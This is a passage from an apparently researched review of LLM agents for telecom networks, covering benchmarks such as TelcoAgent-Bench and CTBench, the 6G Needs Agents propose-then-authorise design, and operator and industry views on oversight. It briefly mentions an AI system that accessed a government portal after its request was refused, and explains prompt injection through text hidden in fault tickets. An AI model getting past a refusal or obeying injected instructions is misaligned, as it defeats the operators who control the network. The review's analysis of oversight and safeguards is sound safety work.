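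Others share Hermes's goal of removing people from the loop. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the European standards body ETSI that aims for networks to detect, predict and repair faults without human intervention. But *LLM4Net* (2025), a draft proposal for internet standards, calls full automation impractical because models hallucinate, operations go wrong and nobody is clearly accountable for the decisions. It proposes that people and LLMs manage networks together. Tong and colleagues likewise call for human oversight and a safe fallback wherever LLM outputs affect a live network.

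Hermes could fit into such an arrangement fairly easily, because a reviewer can read its blueprints. *Aether* (2026) already combines agents with a digital twin to check changes within operators' existing change-management procedures. Nobody has tested whether an engineer can tell a good Hermes blueprint from a bad one in the time an operator would allow. The failed runs from 2024 would be suitable material for that test.

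## Later work: testing agents and limiting what they may do

Hermes has no step for approving changes, and its tests scored only the final estimate. Debbah co-wrote two papers in 2026 that are relevant to these gaps. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether agents follow the correct procedure when they investigate a fault. *6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, May 2026) proposes an architecture in which an agent cannot carry out its own decisions.

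### Testing whether agents follow procedure

The order of checks matters in network repair. An engineer who adjusts a cell before checking its coverage may make a change that nobody needed. Bariah and colleagues, who include staff of GSMA and the US operator AT&T, defined 15 kinds of fault, which they call intents, and wrote a reference sequence of tool calls for each. They expanded these into 49 scenario templates, which set ranges for the measurements. A template for slow downloads, for example, might put the speed between 4 and 15 megabits per second. Each template produced 30 dialogues in English and Arabic, or about 1,470 in all. (The paper calls the templates "blueprints", but they have nothing to do with the plans that Hermes writes.)

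In the test, the agent receives only the engineer's opening description of the problem. It has seven useful tools, such as one that draws a coverage map, and six distractors, such as one that looks up spectrum licences. It must produce a sequence of tool calls and a closing summary.

The sequence score combines completeness with economy:

sequence score = (required steps done in order ÷ required steps) × (1 − extra calls ÷ total calls)

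Suppose a 5G antenna points its beam in the wrong direction. The reference procedure is to draw a coverage map, recommend new settings and open a ticket. An agent that does all three in order, but also looks up phone models and a traffic forecast, makes five calls, two of them unnecessary. It gets 1 for completeness and 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for economy, so its score is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

An agent that skips the map and makes only the other two calls would score 2/3 × 1 = 0.67. The formula therefore gives a higher score to an agent that recommends new settings without looking at the coverage than to one that makes two harmless lookups, even though skipping the map is the worse mistake on a live network.

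Bariah and colleagues also report stricter measures, including how often an agent followed the reference path exactly. They tested eight small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives English results for five of them.

| Model | Sequence score | Exact path | At most one step wrong | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.644 | 30.3% | 45.1% | 0.886 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.616 | 6.7% | 46.9% | 0.849 |
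| Gemma-3-4B | 0.501 | 0.5% | 24.7% | 0.860 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.499 | 0.0% | 14.5% | 0.872 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.289 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.848 |

Granite-3.3-8B, the best model, followed the exact path in only 30% of cases. Its Arabic result was almost the same, although most of the models had slightly lower sequence scores in Arabic.

Llama-3-8B never followed the exact path in English, yet its summaries scored 0.872, close to Granite's 0.886. A supervisor who read only the closing summaries could easily miss the faulty procedure behind them. The summary score is officially called "resolution accuracy", but it measures only how closely the meaning of the agent's text resembles that of a reference summary, so a report that named the wrong cell as the cause might still score well.

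The benchmark's overall reliability score has a different flaw. It rewards models for behaving the same way each time, even when they are wrong. Bariah and colleagues do not publish the weights, but their results fit 0.5 for exact paths, 0.3 for near misses and 0.2 for consistency. Qwen-7B never came within one step of the reference path in English, so its score of 0.147 came entirely from consistency.

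The exact-path figures may also understate the models' ability. The reference procedure ends with a ticket for an overloaded cell but not for a scheduling fault. That difference partly reflects an operator's own rules, and the paper does not specify whether the agents received them, so an agent could propose a sensible plan and still fail. The benchmark also does not test a full loop in which agents interpret the tools' outputs, make a change and check the network again, as Bariah and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer would choose each check based on the result of the last one.

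### How stronger agents compare

The troubleshooting benchmark CTBench comes closer to real work because agents read recorded equipment outputs as they investigate. Codex with GPT-5.5 fully identified 48% of fault causes. Yan and colleagues also gave the tasks to five human experts, who identified 81% of the causes and took 40 to 60 minutes per task. The gap was much smaller for reconstructing routes through the network, where the experts scored 96% and Codex scored 88%.

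Stronger models still had trouble following procedure. Codex diagnosed 60 faults correctly, but in 47 of those cases it skipped at least one check in the experts' procedure, the only procedure the benchmark accepts.

The researchers compared two versions of 19 tasks, one in which a single command revealed the fault directly and one in which the agent had to infer it from other outputs. Codex solved 14 with the direct evidence and 7 without it. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, solved 14 either way, although it did worse than Codex on fault diagnosis overall. With so few tasks, this is only a hint that the effect of losing direct evidence depends on the agent.

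None of the four agents solved more than 11% of the tasks with switched-off interfaces, although this sounds like the simplest kind of fault. The 28 tasks contained 60 switched-off interfaces in total, and an answer counted only if it was complete, so agents may often have found one interface and missed another. In practice, an agent that did this would close the ticket with part of the fault still in place.

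CTBench does not test repairs either, because the agents work with recordings and cannot change any equipment. It measures how well they diagnose a fault, but not what they would do if allowed to fix it.

### Separating proposals from permission

Ferrag and colleagues assume that agents will make mistakes, and try to keep those mistakes from reaching the network. Their design for 6G has four layers. The last column of the table shows how the layers would apply to an operator that wants to save energy at night, an example that is not from the paper.

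| Layer | What it contains | Saving energy at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Radio equipment, core network and edge computing, run by conventional software with predictable timing | Base stations serve phones as usual |
| 2. Semantic abstraction | A structured description of the network's state and the operator's goals | The goal, current traffic and minimum service quality, in a form agents can use |
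| 3. Agentic reasoning | LLM agents that interpret goals, divide up tasks and plan | An agent proposes switching off one station |
| 4. Multi-agent fabric | Agents on devices, at the network's edge and in its core, plus governance agents | Agents coordinate, and a governance agent checks the request |

The description in the second layer has six parts, S = {I, K, P, T, U, G}: the intent, knowledge of the network, policy limits, trust (which agent is asking and what it may do), uncertainty, and context from sensors and digital twins. An agent should therefore have the rules and uncertainties available when it plans, as well as the measurements.

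The central rule is that agents propose actions and a separate mechanism authorises them. In the energy example, the agent would submit a request to switch off the station, in a fixed format, to a standard control interface, which would log it. The governance layer would check the agent's identity, its role and the operator's policies. Because a shutdown could leave customers without service, a digital twin would predict the effect before the request went through. Afterwards, the system would compare the outcome with the prediction and roll the change back if it broke a limit.

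The permission has to come from outside the agent, and a refusal is useful only if the agent has no other way in. Pearce mentions a recent incident in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request had been refused.

The separation also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a fault ticket. The attacker might corrupt the plan, but the resulting request would still have to pass the policy checks.

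How much this protects the network depends on the quality of the checks, which the paper describes only vaguely. It does not specify whether the governance agents would be LLMs or software with fixed rules. If they ran on the same LLM as the planning agent, they might accept the same bad argument. The digital twin could also be wrong, as some of those built by Hermes were. If the planning agent had already used a faulty twin to choose the shutdown, running that twin again would repeat the error. A useful check would need a twin from a different source, or at least measurements from similar past shutdowns.

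### What the 6G experiment measured

Ferrag and colleagues tested about 20 open models, with 135 million to 27 billion parameters, on 6G-Bench, a set of 3,722 multiple-choice questions about networks that support drones. The questions cover 30 kinds of decision, such as whether an agent should trust another system with a computing task. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. The researchers also measured how long a model already loaded into memory took to answer one sample question.

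| Model | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M-Q4 | 22.4% | 117 ms |
| RNJ-1-8B | 70.0% | 499 ms |
| LFM2-24B-Q8 | 77.4% | 426 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.1% | 32,516 ms |

Radio equipment has to make some decisions in under a millisecond, so even the fastest model, at 117 ms, was more than 100 times too slow for them. An agent that wrote out a plan and called several tools would take much longer than that with any of these models. Most of them replied in the test with only about ten tokens (short pieces of text), enough to give the letter of an answer. Qwen3.6-27B produced 1,000, which accounts for most of its 32 seconds.

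The researchers sensibly conclude that the more capable models belong in slower supervisory jobs. Choosing which stations to switch off overnight would fit, since nobody needs that answer within a second. The researchers also suggest running the smallest models, such as SmolLM2-135M, on phones and other devices to sort users' requests. This is harder to defend, because SmolLM2-135M did slightly worse than guessing.

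They also report how often at least one of five attempts was correct on a selection of harder tasks, and treat this as a sign of robustness. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B did best, with 88%. But five random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time, and in a live network nobody would be there to mark which attempt was right.

The experiment tested the models but not the safeguards. Nobody tried to get a forbidden action past the governance layer, checked whether the digital twin would stop a harmful one, or timed a rollback. A model that gets nearly a quarter of its decisions wrong should not act unchecked, so the accuracy figures support having safeguards, but they do not show that these particular safeguards would work.

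The paper also doesn't give people a definite role. It mentions "explicit consent mechanisms" without specifying whose consent they would require. Its research agenda has three phases, and operator oversight appears only in the last, when companies deploy 6G. Ferrag and colleagues argue that choices made in the current study phase will shape the role of AI in 6G for a decade. If they are right, it would be better to decide before deployment where an engineer can step in.

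### Debbah's public position

Debbah has publicly described a more ambitious goal. Annahar's *From TelecomGPT to sovereign AI* (2025), based on an interview that December, reports that he wanted networks to diagnose problems, anticipate failures and optimise their performance "without human intervention". The quoted words are the reporter's paraphrase. In the same interview, he named governance as a problem that must be solved before agents are widely used, and he included transparency and auditability in his account of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself.

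The interview and *6G Needs Agents* conflict less than they seem to, because a network can have strict limits and still run without people if software both proposes and authorises changes. The proposed safeguards restrict what an agent may do, but they do not guarantee that an engineer can review or stop a decision.

Annahar describes base stations and routers that "retrain themselves in real time", a part of the vision that conflicts with the paper. Ferrag and colleagues want standard profiles and certification for agents, and they found that even compressing a model to save memory can change its behaviour. One compressed version of Llama 3.2 fell from 36% to 24% on their test, while a version of Granite 4 rose from 46% to 54%. They conclude that engineers cannot assume a compressed model is as safe as the original. The same caution should apply to an agent that has retrained itself since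 its last inspection.

Organisations close to Debbah's work have taken a more gradual approach. GSMA's *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (February 2026) argues that most existing agent systems were built for general software and fall short on reliability and real-time operation. Telecom agents affect physical infrastructure and must obey safety limits and regulations, so GSMA includes governance and security among its requirements. *The Intelligence Network* (2026), by Khalifa University's Digital Future Institute and the United Arab Emirates operator Du, advises operators to begin where autonomy has clear value and the risk is manageable, such as saving energy in the radio network. Its long-term aim is still "minimal human intervention".

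### What operators and other researchers want

Operators mostly want to expand agents' authority based on results. Philippe Ensarguet, a vice-president at Orange, describes a progression in which agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and finally coordinate work across the network. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) reports his view that operators must establish trust and business value at each step and should not treat autonomy as the goal.

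The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an industry body, takes a similar view. In *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, published in August 2026, it expects AI agents to help operators reach a trusted Level 4, but only after major changes to security, operations and governance. TeleSemana (2026), reporting on the publication, writes that AI seems to be advancing faster than the industry's ability to trust it with the network. NGMN wants agents to use operators' existing automation as tools, within set permissions and under supervision, and to leave time-critical work to predictable software. Fierce Network's *NGMN* reports that each agent would also need its own identity, a traceable history and access limited to what its job requires.

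NGMN also points out that agents from different suppliers have no shared way of describing the network, so they may interpret the same situation differently. For example, one agent could switch off a station to save energy while another was sending users to it. Better safeguards around a single agent would not solve this problem. *6G Needs Agents* proposes coordination between agents for such cases, but its experiment tested each model separately.

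Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to August 2026 in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which provides the most thorough evidence on how far agents have come. They found 13 operational systems that used LLMs to run networks or other computing services. Eight could only read data and help with diagnosis, while five could propose changes or make limited ones. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. No study tested the whole chain of proposing a change, verifying it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back, which is essentially the chain that Ferrag and colleagues propose. The review covers published work, so companies may have more advanced systems.

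Bilal and colleagues recommend an "operational assurance contract". For each level of autonomy, it specifies which tools an agent may use, what evidence it must collect, which checks it must pass, and when it must stop or undo a change. It also limits the agent's time and number of tool calls, so that an agent that is making no progress has to hand the problem to a person. The checks include human approval, policy rules, tests that the network still meets its basic requirements, and trial runs on a small part of the network.

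They also want evaluators to examine an agent's record of tool calls and results as well as its final answer. The TelcoAgent-Bench results show why this record also matters when engineers approve changes. An engineer who approved a change based on a summary like Llama-3-8B's would not know which checks the agent had skipped. The engineer could find out from the full record if the operator allowed enough time to read it.
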